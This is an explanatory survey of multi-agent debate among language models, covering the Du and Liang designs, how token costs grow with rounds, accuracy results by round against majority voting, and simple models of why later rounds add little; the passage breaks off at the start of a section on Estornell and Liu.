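# Fixed adversarial intensity in multi-agent debate and the diminishing returns of continued argument

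## How a multi-agent debate runs, and what is fixed in advance

Multi-agent debate is a technique for getting more accurate answers from language models. Several models, called debaters, answer the same question, read one another's answers, argue and revise, and the system then reduces their answers to one final answer. The debaters may be copies of one model or different models. A round is one turn in which every debater gives an answer. The debaters usually work alone in round 1, and from round 2 onwards each debater's prompt includes the others' answers. The first designs date from 2023, and researchers have since applied the technique to mathematics problems, factual questions, translation and medical diagnosis.

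A much simpler alternative to debate is a majority vote, which puts a question to several models, or to one model several times, and takes the most common answer without discussion. This is the cheapest way to combine several answers, so a debate is worth running only if it beats the vote by enough to justify the extra tokens it uses. Tokens are the units of text by which providers meter the use of a model, and each is about three quarters of an English word.

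"Debate" also has an older meaning in AI research. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed checking the accuracy and safety of powerful AI systems by having the systems argue while humans assess the argument. *MADA-RL* (2026), on training small models to debate, distinguishes that adversarial procedure from multi-agent debate, which it calls deliberative because models show each other their answers and revise them. The two overlap somewhat, since one of the two founding designs of multi-agent debate has opposed sides and a judge.

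### Equal debaters who revise

Most later work copies the design in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024), which first appeared in 2023. A program sends the question to each debater separately and collects their answers and reasoning. It then sends each debater a new prompt containing the others' answers and requests an updated response. It repeats this step with the latest answers until the preset number of rounds is over. If the debaters still disagree then, the program takes the majority answer.

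In one of the paper's examples, a debater corrects its answer over three rounds. The two debaters had to find the total number of gems in a treasure chest holding 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. In round 1, one debater correctly answered 595, while the other used trial and error and answered 225. In round 2, the mistaken debater adopted its peer's correct number of rubies (140) but then subtracted 35 from the emeralds and answered 560. It reached 595 in round 3, and the other debater kept its correct answer throughout.

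Du and colleagues mostly used three debaters and two rounds, citing computational expense. In their released code, the two rounds include the initial independent answers, so the debaters revise exactly once. The script for grade-school mathematics also doesn't check for agreement, so three debaters that give the same answer in round 1 still go through round 2. This is a fixed-round debate, with the same number of rounds for every question regardless of difficulty.

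With that setting and GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, a single model solved 77% of the grade-school problems, a majority vote solved 81%, and the debate solved 85%. Du and colleagues reported a margin of about four points for each figure, roughly equal to the gap between the vote and the debate.

The debaters in this design are not assigned positions to defend. How firmly they hold to their own answers depends on a phrase in the revision prompt. One version calls for an update "based off the opinion of other agents". Another presents those opinions only "as additional advice", which makes debaters give more weight to their own answers and so lengthens the debate. Even so, the models conceded easily, and Du and colleagues suspected that training on human feedback had made them agreeable.

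### Two sides and a judge

In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) described a failure they named degeneration of thought, in which a model that is confident of an answer produces no new ideas when asked to reflect, even when the answer is wrong. To counter this, they built opposition into the debate.

An affirmative and a negative debater speak in a fixed order. An opening prompt gives both the topic and the limit on rounds, and sets a tone that Liang and colleagues call "tit for tat". The default wording is fairly mild: "It's not necessary to fully agree with each other's perspectives". The negative side gets a blunter instruction, "You disagree with the affirmative side's points", and has to give reasons and its own answer. Each debater receives the full debate history before it speaks.

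A third model acts as judge. After every round, it decides whether the debate has produced a correct solution, and ends the debate if so. If the debate reaches its round limit without such a decision, the judge extracts a final answer from the whole history. Liang and colleagues set the limit at three rounds.

Their translation example shows both outcomes of the judge's test. The Chinese sentence literally refers to eating up an enemy division, and the affirmative side translated it that way. The negative side proposed "eliminate". After the first exchange, the judge found no clear preference, so the debate continued. After the second, it chose "eliminate", the military sense of the phrase.

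A judge is a model that scores the arguments or picks the final answer, and a moderator is the program or model that runs the debate and decides whether it continues. Liang and colleagues gave both jobs to one model, which they call the judge in the paper and address as "a moderator" in the prompt. In their design, the negative side already reads the affirmative side's answer in round 1, so the two sides never give independent answers that could be put to a vote.

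Both designs are still in use, and systems often combine parts of the two. *MADA-RL* follows Du's procedure but uses models trained to generate answers in round 1 and models trained to criticise them in later rounds. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), two debaters each write an opening, a rebuttal and a closing statement, and a moderator gives a verdict. Every question therefore takes seven model calls, and the debate cannot end early. The documentation of AgentScope, a software library for building such systems, stays closer to Liang's version. After each round, the program asks a moderator whether the debate has finished, and it stops if it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

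Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found three common ways that published systems reach a decision: majority vote, a judge, or consensus, meaning that no debater still objects. Whatever the method, almost all the papers he reviewed also stop the debate after a fixed number of rounds, if only to prevent an endless loop.

### Rounds and adversarial intensity

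Before seeing any questions, a designer chooses the number of rounds, or at least the maximum, and the adversarial intensity. Adversarial intensity is how strongly instructions or training rewards push the debaters to oppose one another. Du's debaters get one polite revision prompt in every round. Liang's negative side is told to disagree throughout, even when the affirmative side was right from the start.

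Chang and Chang (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence*, object to this second choice. They say that Liang and colleagues kept adversarial intensity fixed throughout the debate, which wasted tokens once contention had become unproductive. Chang and Chang argue that early rounds should explore alternatives and later rounds should consolidate, and their own controller, MACI, lowers contention as the debate goes on.

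This description of Liang's design is only half right. The stance was fixed, but the judge could end the debate after any round, and on the translation task it usually did so after the first. Chang and Chang acknowledge this in their own comparison of methods, where they list Liang's stopping rule as "heuristic" and use "fixed" only for voting schemes with a set number of samples. With a limit of three rounds, unproductive argument could waste two rounds at most, and only on questions where the judge did not stop the debate once the argument was over.

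A debate can waste tokens in two ways. The debaters may keep opposing each other after they run out of useful objections, which is a problem of intensity. The rounds may also continue after everyone agrees, as they do in Du's design, which is hardly adversarial at all. Lowering the intensity does not reduce this second kind of waste; only changing the number of rounds would. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026), on debate for formulating optimisation problems, likewise concludes that one fixed number of rounds may not suit every type of problem.

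### What the rounds cost

The number of tokens a debate uses depends on how much text the debaters reread. Suppose there are three debaters, the question is 200 tokens long, and each answer is 500 tokens. In round 1, each debater reads the question and writes an answer. That makes 700 tokens per debater and 2,100 for the round, counting everything read or written except the instructions.

Suppose first that from round 2 onwards each debater reads the question and the three answers from the previous round, including its own. Each debater then takes in 1,700 tokens and writes 500, so the three together use 6,600 tokens per round. This total stays the same however long the debate runs. With 2,100 tokens for round 1, five rounds use 2,100 + 4 × 6,600 = 28,500 tokens. *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (2026) counts tokens in this way.

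If each debater rereads the whole transcript, every round adds three answers, totaling 1,500 tokens, that all three debaters must read in later rounds. Each round therefore uses 4,500 more tokens than the one before.

| Round | Reading the last round only: cost of the round | Total so far | Reading the whole transcript: cost of the round | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,100 | 2,100 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
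| 2 | 6,600 | 8,700 | 6,600 | 8,700 |
| 3 | 6,600 | 15,300 | 11,100 | 19,800 |
| 4 | 6,600 | 21,900 | 15,600 | 35,400 |
| 5 | 6,600 | 28,500 | 20,100 | 55,500 |

For N debaters, R rounds, a question of q tokens and answers of a tokens, the totals are:

- reading the last round only: R·N·(q + a) + (R − 1)·N²·a
- reading the whole transcript: R·N·(q + a) + ½·R·(R − 1)·N²·a

The first term, which covers reading the question and writing the answers, is the same in both, and only the rereading differs. When N debaters each read N answers of a tokens, they read N²·a tokens altogether. If they read only the last round, they do this once for each round except the final one, or R − 1 times, and the total grows in proportion to the rounds. If they read the whole transcript, they reread the answers of round 1 in R − 1 later rounds, those of round 2 in R − 2, and so on down to one, for a total of ½·R·(R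 − 1) rereadings, which grows with the square of R. *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) also reports quadratic growth in both the number of debaters and the number of rounds. Going from five rounds to ten would take the example from 28,500 to 61,500 tokens if debaters read only the last round, and from 55,500 to 223,500 if they read everything.

Up to round 2 it makes no difference which of the two a designer picks, because the last round is the whole transcript. Du's usual setting stops there. But in the code that Du and colleagues released, each debater's conversation simply accumulates, so anyone who raises the number of rounds in it pays the quadratic price. (The mathematics script repeats the question in every revision prompt as well, which would add another 6,000 tokens over five rounds of the example.)

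Published token counts differ in what they include. *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection* (2025) leaves out the rereading of the question and of a debater's own answer, so its formula would give 20,100 tokens where the count above gives 28,500. Liang and colleagues reported that their debate used 2.46 times as many tokens as one model reasoning step by step, but they counted only the tokens that the models generated. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* also counts only generated tokens. In the five-round example, the debaters generate 7,500 tokens whether they read the last round or the whole transcript, so counting only those tokens would miss about three quarters of the total in the first case and 86% in the second. Tokens read usually cost less than tokens generated, so the difference is smaller in money,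 but it remains.

A model can also handle only a limited amount of text at once. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) treats this limit as shared, so the question and the peers' messages reduce the space left for reasoning. Each additional debater reduces that space by one message, and keeping the full transcript can only reduce it further. Du and colleagues had already noticed that models struggled to process the context of longer debates, and they tried summarising the other debaters' answers before passing them on. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) instead cuts each peer's reasoning to 140 tokens. In the example, with last-round reading, that would reduce the total for five rounds from 28,500 tokens to just under 20,000.

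An independent answer uses 700 tokens in the example, so the tokens for a two-round debate would be enough for a majority vote among 12 answers. The tokens for five rounds would be enough for 40 answers if the debaters read only the last round, and 79 if they read the whole transcript.

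## What each further round adds to accuracy

The extra tokens used in a longer debate are justified only if the later rounds make the final answer more accurate. A round's yield is the change in expected accuracy it brings. In most published tests, the yield is largest in round 2, the first exchange, and close to zero afterwards. Adding debaters has usually helped more than adding rounds, but the differences are small, and several tests are too small to measure them well.

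### Accuracy as debates get longer

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, ran published debate designs on 13 sets of questions, some with images. They tracked accuracy across rounds for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on the MATH set of competition problems, and for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that also reads images, on MathVista. Accuracy fluctuated or levelled off in both cases, and on MATH it fell slightly after the first few rounds.

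Li and colleagues also varied the number of debaters from two to six. Accuracy on MATH was 53.4%, 55.8%, 53.4%, 57.0% and 56.6%, and on MathVista it was 66.6%, 67.8%, 67.2%, 66.4% and 70.2%. They conclude that more debaters generally help. Six debaters did beat two on both sets, but accuracy did not rise steadily in between. Four debaters did no better than two on MATH, and five did worst on MathVista. With 500 questions per set, the whole gain from two debaters to six is 16 questions on MATH and 18 on MathVista.

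Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, got a similar result with a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Extra rounds lowered accuracy with two debaters and had no noticeable effect with more than two. Adding debaters raised accuracy until there were four, and lowered it beyond that. They say the result on rounds agrees with earlier work, including Kaesberg's 2025 study of voting and consensus in debates.

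A designer with a fixed budget has to choose between more debaters and more rounds. In *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling*, Yang, Yi and colleagues (2025) allowed every method at most 16 answers per question, which they split among eight debaters for two rounds, four debaters for four rounds, or two debaters for eight rounds. The table shows accuracy in percent for six of their models, first on MATH500, which has 500 problems of mixed difficulty, and then on AIME, the much harder 2024 and 2025 papers of an American mathematics competition.

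| Model | Vote among 16 answers | 8 debaters, 2 rounds | 4 debaters, 4 rounds | 2 debaters, 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5 / 2.2 | 59.1 / 4.4 | 52.9 / 4.4 | 51.5 / 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 72.1 / 8.9 | 72.0 / 10.0 | 71.3 / 11.1 | 69.2 / 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3 / 15.6 | 80.2 / 16.7 | 78.1 / 14.4 | 76.0 / 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.1 / 20.6 | 82.3 / 20.0 | 80.8 / 16.7 | 78.3 / 15.6 |
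| GPT-4o-mini | 78.4 / 16.7 | 78.8 / 13.3 | 77.4 / 13.3 | 77.2 / 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 79.8 / 16.7 | 79.2 / 13.3 | 79.0 / 13.3 | 77.2 / 11.7 |

On MATH500, every model became less accurate each time the same budget went into fewer debaters and more rounds. On AIME, the eight-round debate was always the least accurate.

This test does not isolate the effect of length, however, because the debates with more rounds have fewer debaters. Yang and colleagues also end a debate as soon as all the debaters agree, and early agreement is much more likely between two debaters than among eight. Two debaters that give the same wrong answer in round 1 therefore stop after two answers out of a possible 16. Some of the poor results of the eight-round debates probably come from debates that ended well before round 8.

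In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) varied the length of the debate while keeping the debaters the same. The debaters solve a logic puzzle whose players are knights (who always tell the truth), knaves (who always lie) and spies (who may do either). They must work out each player's role from the players' statements. They discuss one player at a time, and after each discussion every debater restates its solution for the whole puzzle. The shorter debates made one full pass over the players, and the longer ones made two.

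Across 745 games, a second pass was associated with a 1.9-percentage-point rise in the share of roles the group got right (standard error 1.5). The 95% interval runs from about −1 to +5 points, so the result is consistent with either no effect or a useful gain. In a six-player puzzle, the debaters revise their solutions six times before the second pass begins, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much a second or third exchange adds.

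The same regression estimates that an additional debater adds 6.6 points. Wu and colleagues went from three debaters to four by adding the strongest model, so the estimate doesn't separate the effect of group size from that of model quality, which weakens it as evidence for adding debaters rather than rounds.

The effect of the first pass is much clearer. With six players, the group's combined solution was completely right in 6% of puzzles before the debate and in 47% after it. A supervising model breaks ties in the final vote, which may account for some of this gain, but it cannot account for the individual debaters' improvement from 27% to 56%.

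*Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a single exchange can achieve. Two small models judge whether a character's behaviour in a short story fits the etiquette of a given country, using 2,600 stories from 75 countries. Each model gives a decision, comments on the other's, and decides again, which makes two rounds. If they still disagree, a larger judge model decides.

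With Llama-3 and Gemma-2 as debaters, one exchange followed by a judge reached 79.7% accuracy, compared with 63.7% and 68.9% for the two models alone. A selector that always picked the correct initial decision when either model had one would have scored 82.6%, so the exchange and judge closed nearly four fifths of the gap between Gemma-2 alone and that score. The judge scores 79.2% when it answers the questions by itself, so a user who can run it might well skip the debate. But the exchange had already raised Gemma-2's accuracy from 68.9% to 76.7% before the judge was involved.

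### Where longer debates have helped

Agora-Opt, the system in *From Soliloquy to Agora*, is the clearest case of a gain in later rounds. Two teams built on different language models each turn a description of a business problem into an optimisation program, which a solver runs to produce a number. The teams then see each other's formulations and results and revise until their numbers match or the rounds run out. Rounds count from zero, so round 1 is the first exchange.

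On IndustryOR, a set of industrial problems, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 74.0% in the rounds after the first exchange. On NL4Opt, which is easier, accuracy fell from 93.4% to 92.5% when the limit was raised from two exchanges to three. Both changes are small compared with the gain from the first exchange on a set of complex linear programs, where accuracy rose from 54.1% to 79.3%.

That jump may have little to do with debate. The starting figure, 54.1%, is also what GPT-4o scores alone on those problems. The GPT-4o team, which can look up solved examples in a memory, scores 79.3% before any debate. If the curve starts from the plain model, its first step reflects the team's tools and memory. On IndustryOR, the 71.0% also matches the DeepSeek team's score before debating, which would mean the later rounds supplied the entire gain over the better team.

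One example shows why a later round can matter. The task is to mix two brands of paint, sold in cans, as cheaply as possible. The GPT-4o team correctly required whole cans, at a cost of $78.00. The DeepSeek team allowed fractions of a can and got $68.06. In the first exchange, each team persuaded the other, so they swapped positions and still disagreed. In the second, they swapped back. In the third, the GPT-4o team kept its position and the DeepSeek team switched to whole cans.

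A debate cut off after one or two exchanges would have made no progress on this question. However, the stopping rule only checks that the two numbers match. If the teams had agreed on a fractional number of cans, the debate would have ended just as quickly with the wrong answer.

*From Soliloquy to Agora* attributes the pattern to problem difficulty, with debate repairing mistakes on hard problems and introducing needless changes on easy ones. Some results support this. When the same debate procedure combined two small specialised models, accuracy on IndustryOR was 53%, against 40% for the better of the two alone, but on the easier NL4Opt it was 96.7%, against 97.7%. However, OPT-Principled is among the sets where accuracy fluctuated or fell in later rounds, and it is one of the hardest in the collection, with plain GPT-4o solving 16% of it. On the logic puzzles of Wu and colleagues, the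 gain from debate shrank as the puzzles grew, from 52 points with four players to 33 with eight.

The effect of debate may also depend on whether a question tests reasoning or knowledge. Debaters may be able to recognise a correct derivation when they see it, but they can't check a fact they don't know. Li and colleagues report larger gains on reasoning than on knowledge questions, and *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that debate lowered accuracy every time on CommonSenseQA, a set of common-sense questions.

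But Li and colleagues measure those gains against a single answer, and a majority vote also improves mathematics scores. Compared with a vote among five answers, their results for Du's design show the opposite pattern. Debate beat the vote on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with all five models they tried, by 0.4 to 2.0 points, but on MATH with only two of the five. Much of the apparent benefit of debate in mathematics therefore came from having several attempts.

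The solver more convincingly explains what sets Agora-Opt apart. Each revision produces a new program and a new result, so the debaters in round 3 have evidence that did not exist in round 1. On OPT-Principled, both teams started with wrong answers on 34% of the problems, and the debate still reached the right answer on about a quarter of those. Two models choosing between the teams' original answers recovered none of them, because both answers were wrong. Debaters who see only each other's text have no comparable source of new information. This explanation is plausible but not demonstrated, since no experiment described here runs the same debate with and without the solver's results.

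### Debate against a vote at similar cost

A debate that improves on its first round may still be less accurate than a majority vote. In *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five debate designs on nine benchmarks and found that they did not consistently beat simpler methods using one model, even with more computation. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues likewise say recent work shows that plain debate often does worse than a majority vote while using more computation.

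Yang and colleagues' figures in the table above fit that verdict on ordinary problems. On MATH500, the vote beat every form of debate for five of the six models. On AIME, some form of debate beat the vote for the three smallest models, but not for the other three. Yang and colleagues suggest that on very hard problems the independent answers vary so widely that no correct majority forms, while debaters can still recognise a rare correct solution when one of them finds it. However, the AIME results come from only 60 problems, so debate's 2.2-point lead for the 3-billion-parameter model amounts to little more than one problem.

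Setups that produce the same number of answers can use very different numbers of tokens. In the earlier example, with a 200-token question, 500-token answers and debaters that read only the previous round, a vote among 16 answers uses 11,200 tokens. Two debaters over eight rounds use 25,200, four over four rounds use 35,200, and eight over two rounds use 43,200, because every debater reads all the others' answers. The debate format that did best on MATH500, with eight debaters and two rounds, would use nearly four times as many tokens as the vote it mostly failed to beat. It would also use more than two debaters over eight rounds, so the advice to use more debaters and fewer rounds applies to accuracy per answer, and not necessarily to accuracy per token.

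On the same assumptions, Li and colleagues' five-answer vote also uses fewer tokens (3,500) than the debate they compared it with (8,700), which had three debaters and two rounds. Averaged over seven sets of text questions, the debate's score ranged from 0.2 points below the vote's to 1.3 points above it, depending on the model.

Some comparisons favour debate. Wunderlich and colleagues estimated the running time of each method, counting both the arithmetic and the time it takes to move the model through the processor's memory. A single step-by-step answer scored 64.3%. The best vote, among ten answers, scored 68.7%, and the best debate, with four debaters and two rounds, scored 70.0% in a comparable running time. Part of that 1.3-point difference may come from how the scores were selected. Each is the best of several configurations tried on the same questions, which favours the method with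 more configurations to choose from, and debate had two parameters to vary where the vote had one. Even taken at face value, the result supports a two-round debate, not a long one. Another method, mixture-of-agents, scored higher still at 71.4%. It passes several answers through successive layers of models that combine them, and each layer reads only the output of the one before.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, make the most developed case for debate. They accept that the usual designs often lose to a single model, and they blame the debaters' incentives. They argue that debaters told to win will mislead the judge, while those nudged towards agreement will drop objections that should have changed the result. Their protocol, ColMAD, asks two debaters to supply evidence the other has missed, concede correct points,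 and name the weaknesses of their own case. A program checks that their quotations appear in the source text, and a judge gives the verdict. The protocol skips the debate if the two models agree at the start.

The main task is to decide whether another model's response contains an error. Chen and colleagues score it with F2, which combines precision P (the share of reported errors that are real) and recall R (the share of real errors that get reported):

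F2 = 5·P·R / (4·P + R)

The formula gives recall more weight, so a missed error lowers the score more than a false alarm does. Over ten runs, ColMAD beat the stronger of its two models by 2.6 points in one pairing and 2.1 in another. It also beat repeated sampling of either model when both methods used the same number of tokens. A vote over repeated samples from both models levelled off at about 82 points, below ColMAD.

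These comparisons are careful but narrower than the headline suggests. Both pairings use the same two models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, with the roles swapped. When GPT-4o-mini debated the weaker Mistral Small, ColMAD scored 79.4, which is 1.5 points below GPT-4o-mini alone. ColMAD brought no gain on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. On AIME 2024, with 16 calls each, it scored 20% against 13% for the better single model, a difference of two problems out of 30. With four or eight calls, it scored lower than the single model.

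So the defence supports only the narrower claim that two comparably good models that make different mistakes can do better together than either can by repetition, if the debate brings out evidence. It does not justify long debates. Chen and colleagues found that ColMAD's score stayed about the same as they added rounds, while the competitive design's score fell. They rightly count this as robustness, but it also means that the additional rounds used tokens for little or no improvement.

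### Why small yields are hard to measure

Chance alone could produce many of these changes. Suppose one more round turns b wrong final answers into right ones and c right ones into wrong ones, on a test of n questions. The yield is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is roughly √(b + c)/n. If a round corrects 30 answers out of 500 and spoils 20, the yield is 2 points with a standard error of 1.4, so the result is compatible with a true yield of zero. When a round changes one answer in ten, a test needs about 4,000 questions before a yield of 1 point is two standard errors above zero. Most of the tests in this section have between 60 and 1,000 questions.

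IndustryOR's scores are all whole percentages, which suggests it has 100 problems, so its three-point rise would be three problems. Even if no other answers changed, all three would change in the same direction by chance one time in four. The drop on NL4Opt is even smaller. Yang and colleagues averaged three runs for their open models but ran GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini only once because of the cost. Repeating runs reduces the effect of the models' randomness, but it doesn't make up for the small number of questions.

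Benchmarks near their ceiling add a bias against later rounds. At 93.4% on NL4Opt, only 6.6 points remain to gain. A round that spoils one in a hundred right answers must correct about one in seven of the wrong ones to break even, and those are questions the debaters have already failed to solve. Wunderlich and colleagues sorted their questions by how often the model solved them in 20 separate attempts. With 15 to 20 times the compute used for a single answer, accuracy rose from 94.4% to 96.6% on the easy questions and from 8.4% to 17.4% on the hard ones. These figures pool debate with the other methods, so they don't isolate the effect of argument. They do mean that a benchmark full of easy questions will produce a flat accuracy curve almost regardless of what the debaters do.

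Average accuracy can also stay flat while many individual answers change. In one test by Yang and colleagues, with four debaters over four rounds, the debate ended with the right answer in 64% of the cases where only one debater had it at the start. A vote at the start would have gotten nearly all of those cases wrong. Debate did not beat the vote overall on the same kind of problem, so it must have lost accuracy on other cases. Yang and colleagues did observe right answers turning wrong, though less often than wrong answers turning right. On the puzzles used by Wu and colleagues, debaters who began in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time. Those who began in a wrong majority ended up right in at most 34% of cases, and in under 4% with the weakest model.

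Li and colleagues examined 100 debates that ended in a wrong answer. In 65 of them, the debaters had reinforced one another's mistakes, and a further round of the same argument seems unlikely to help. In another 17, the right answer came up during the debate but the final selection missed it, so the selection step needed fixing.

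## Why the gain from argument shrinks

A round of debate corrects some wrong answers and makes some right ones wrong. As accuracy rises, there are fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to lose, so each round gains less even if the debaters argue as well as before. Debaters also tend to follow the majority whether or not it is right, and they would make many of their revisions even without peers.

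### A model with two rates

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are convenient rather than measured. Let p be the share of answers that are right before a round. The correction rate, a, is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right during the round, and the corruption rate, b, is the chance that a right answer becomes wrong. Accuracy after the round is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Subtracting p gives the yield:

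a − (a + b)p = (a + b) × (a/(a + b) − p)

The yield is zero when p equals a/(a + b), so accuracy settles there. Each round closes a fraction a + b of the remaining distance, so each yield is 1 − a − b times the previous one.

If a = 0.3, b = 0.1 and independent answers are right 60% of the time, accuracy approaches a limit of 75%. In round 2, the first exchange, the debaters correct 12 of the 40 wrong answers in every hundred and spoil 6 of the 60 right ones, a net gain of 6 percentage points. In round 3 they correct 10.2 and spoil 6.6, so the gain falls to 3.6 points.

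To decide when to stop, the user also has to choose how many tokens accuracy is worth. Suppose replacing a wrong answer with a right one is worth 300,000 tokens. The token counts below come from the earlier example of three debaters who write 500-token answers.

| Round | Yield (points) | Accuracy after (%) | Value of the yield (tokens) | Cost, reading the last round only | Cost, reading the whole transcript |
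|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 66.0 | 18,000 | 6,600 | 6,600 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 69.6 | 10,800 | 6,600 | 11,100 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 71.8 | 6,480 | 6,600 | 15,600 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 73.1 | 3,888 | 6,600 | 20,100 |

If the debaters read only the last round, the third exchange (round 4) uses slightly more tokens than its gain in accuracy is worth, so the debate should stop after round 3. If they reread the whole transcript, the second exchange (round 3) already uses more than its gain is worth, so the debate should stop after round 2. Placing a much higher value on accuracy justifies only a little more debate. With last-round reading, round 4 is worthwhile once a right answer is worth about 306,000 tokens, and round 5 only once it is worth about 509,000.

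The limit can also lie below the starting accuracy. With the same two rates and a starting accuracy of 85%, the debaters correct 4.5 answers in a hundred and spoil 8.5, so accuracy falls by 4 points. It falls even though they are three times as likely to correct a given wrong answer as to spoil a given right one, because right answers outnumber wrong ones by more than five to one. This is one reason debate can help on a hard benchmark and hurt on an easy one.

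The model's weakest assumption is that its rates are constant. Some mistakes are easy to spot, and others are too hard for any debater in the group to spot. Suppose that half of the wrong answers have a 60% chance of correction in each round and the other half have none. The average correction rate is 30% in the first round, but the debaters correct the easy mistakes first, so it falls to 17% in the second and 8% in the third. Yields then shrink faster than in the table. In a deadlock, where the debaters keep repeating opposed answers, both rates are zero.

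### Looking one round ahead

The calculation above compares only the next round's cost and value, not those of later rounds. This is enough whenever each round yields less than the one before and costs at least as much. If round 4 is worth less than it costs, rounds 5 and 6 are worth even less, so continuing the debate can't make up the loss.

The rule fails when a breakthrough comes late. Suppose the next three rounds would add 1, 1 and 8 points and use 6,600 tokens each. The first is worth only 3,000 tokens, so the rule stops the debate. Together, the three rounds are worth 30,000 tokens and use 19,800, so stopping forfeits a net gain of 10,200. In the paint-mixing problem in *From Soliloquy to Agora*, for example, the two teams made no progress until the third exchange. A rule based on the next three rounds combined would avoid the mistake, but it would require an estimate of yields that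 nobody has observed yet.

A stopping rule fitted to a benchmark's average curve will end debate too early on questions where the breakthrough comes late, because a few such questions among 500 barely change the average.

### Why expected belief may not move at all

In the two-rate model, argument helps at first and then stops helping. But Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved in *Debate or Vote* that, under certain assumptions, a debater's expected belief in the right answer stays the same from one round to the next, so on average, even the first exchange doesn't help.

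In the model, each debater holds a positive weight for every possible answer and gives an answer with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. After each round, each debater adds one to an answer's weight for every debater that gave that answer, including itself. Suppose five identical debaters each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. On average, three of the five answer correctly, which makes the weights 6 and 4 and keeps the probability at 0.6. If four answer correctly, the probability rises to 0.7, and if only two do, it falls to 0.5. Averaged over all possible draws, the probability stays at 0.6, so the process is a martingale.

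The theorem's one condition is that a debater's belief equals the average belief of those it hears from. This holds when identical debaters all read one another or when each works alone. It can fail when debaters read only some of their peers. With three debaters in a line, for instance, the middle one hears from both ends while each end hears only from the middle, and their beliefs diverge. Debaters that start with different beliefs also break the condition, but if they all read one another and have equal total weights, a pooled belief for the group still stays constant.

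A vote, by contrast, turns a small advantage into a larger one. With two possible answers, five independent debaters that are each right 60% of the time give a correct majority 68.3% of the time. Choi and colleagues' general theorem covers any number K of possible answers. If the right answer leads the next most likely one by a margin Δ, and the number of voters N exceeds K/Δ², the chance of a correct vote is at least

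1 − exp(−N × (Δ/√K − 1/√N)²)

In this example Δ is 0.2, so the bound applies only with more than 50 voters. The 68.3% comes from adding up the possible votes directly.

By the same arithmetic, a majority vote is less accurate after one exchange than before it. The exchange leaves each debater's expected accuracy at 60%, but it gives all five the same revised belief, which is sometimes 0.7 and sometimes 0.5. Averaged over these cases, the vote is right 66.7% of the time, down 1.5 points. The debaters are now more likely to be wrong together, so the vote corrects fewer of their individual errors.

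Choi and colleagues' experiments show a trend in the same direction. They ran five debaters on seven question sets and counted only the exchanges as rounds. With Qwen2.5-7B, a vote among the independent answers averaged 76.9% accuracy, while debate averaged 73.8% after two exchanges, 71.1% after three and 70.5% after five. With Llama 3.1 8B, the vote averaged 72.4% and debate averaged 69.3%, 67.9% and 67.6%.

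These losses are larger than the theory suggests, and the evidence for constant belief is weaker than it looks. Choi and colleagues plotted the debaters' average accuracy over five rounds and found it nearly flat on most tasks. But the plot seems to begin after the first exchange, since Qwen alone scores 81.4% on arithmetic and the debaters average 54.0% in the plot's first round. If so, the plot omits a drop of about 27 points. Accuracy on formal logic also kept falling within the plot, from 49.4% to 40.5%. The successive falls were 4.5, 2.4, 1.0 and 1.1 points, which looks more like the two-rate model approaching a lower limit than like constant belief.

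The theorem's most important assumption is that debaters update by counting how many agents give each answer. An answer with a sound proof adds as much weight as one with a blunder, so the model leaves out the ability to recognise a better argument, which is the one thing debate is supposed to add. The theorem shows that debate without this ability brings no average gain. Whether real debaters have this ability is an empirical question.

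To measure the value of such an ability, Choi and colleagues checked each answer against the solution and kept any debater that was right from changing its answer. After five exchanges, Qwen's average accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 70.8% in a matching ordinary debate and 76.9% for the vote. They also tried two versions that don't need the solution. In one, a debater that agrees with the majority keeps its answer, and in the other, a debater adopts the majority answer with a probability of 30%. These averaged 75.2% and 75.8% after five exchanges, which made up most, but not all, of the ordinary debate's shortfall against the vote.

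Part of the gain that earlier work credited to the first exchange may have come from formatting. On grade-school mathematics, Choi and colleagues compared an older way of extracting answers from the models' text with their own, which has each debater state its final answer in a fixed format. Debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0% under the older method, but under the new one debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. Revising gives a debater another chance to state its answer in a form the extraction program can read, and that kind of gain soon runs out.

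### When the majority settles the question

In *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), Estornell and Liu use a different model of how debaters update, in which majorities reinforce themselves. They assume that a debater forms an underlying reading of the question, which they call a concept, and bases its answer on it. Each response the debater reads shifts the odds between possible concepts, and these shifts multiply together.

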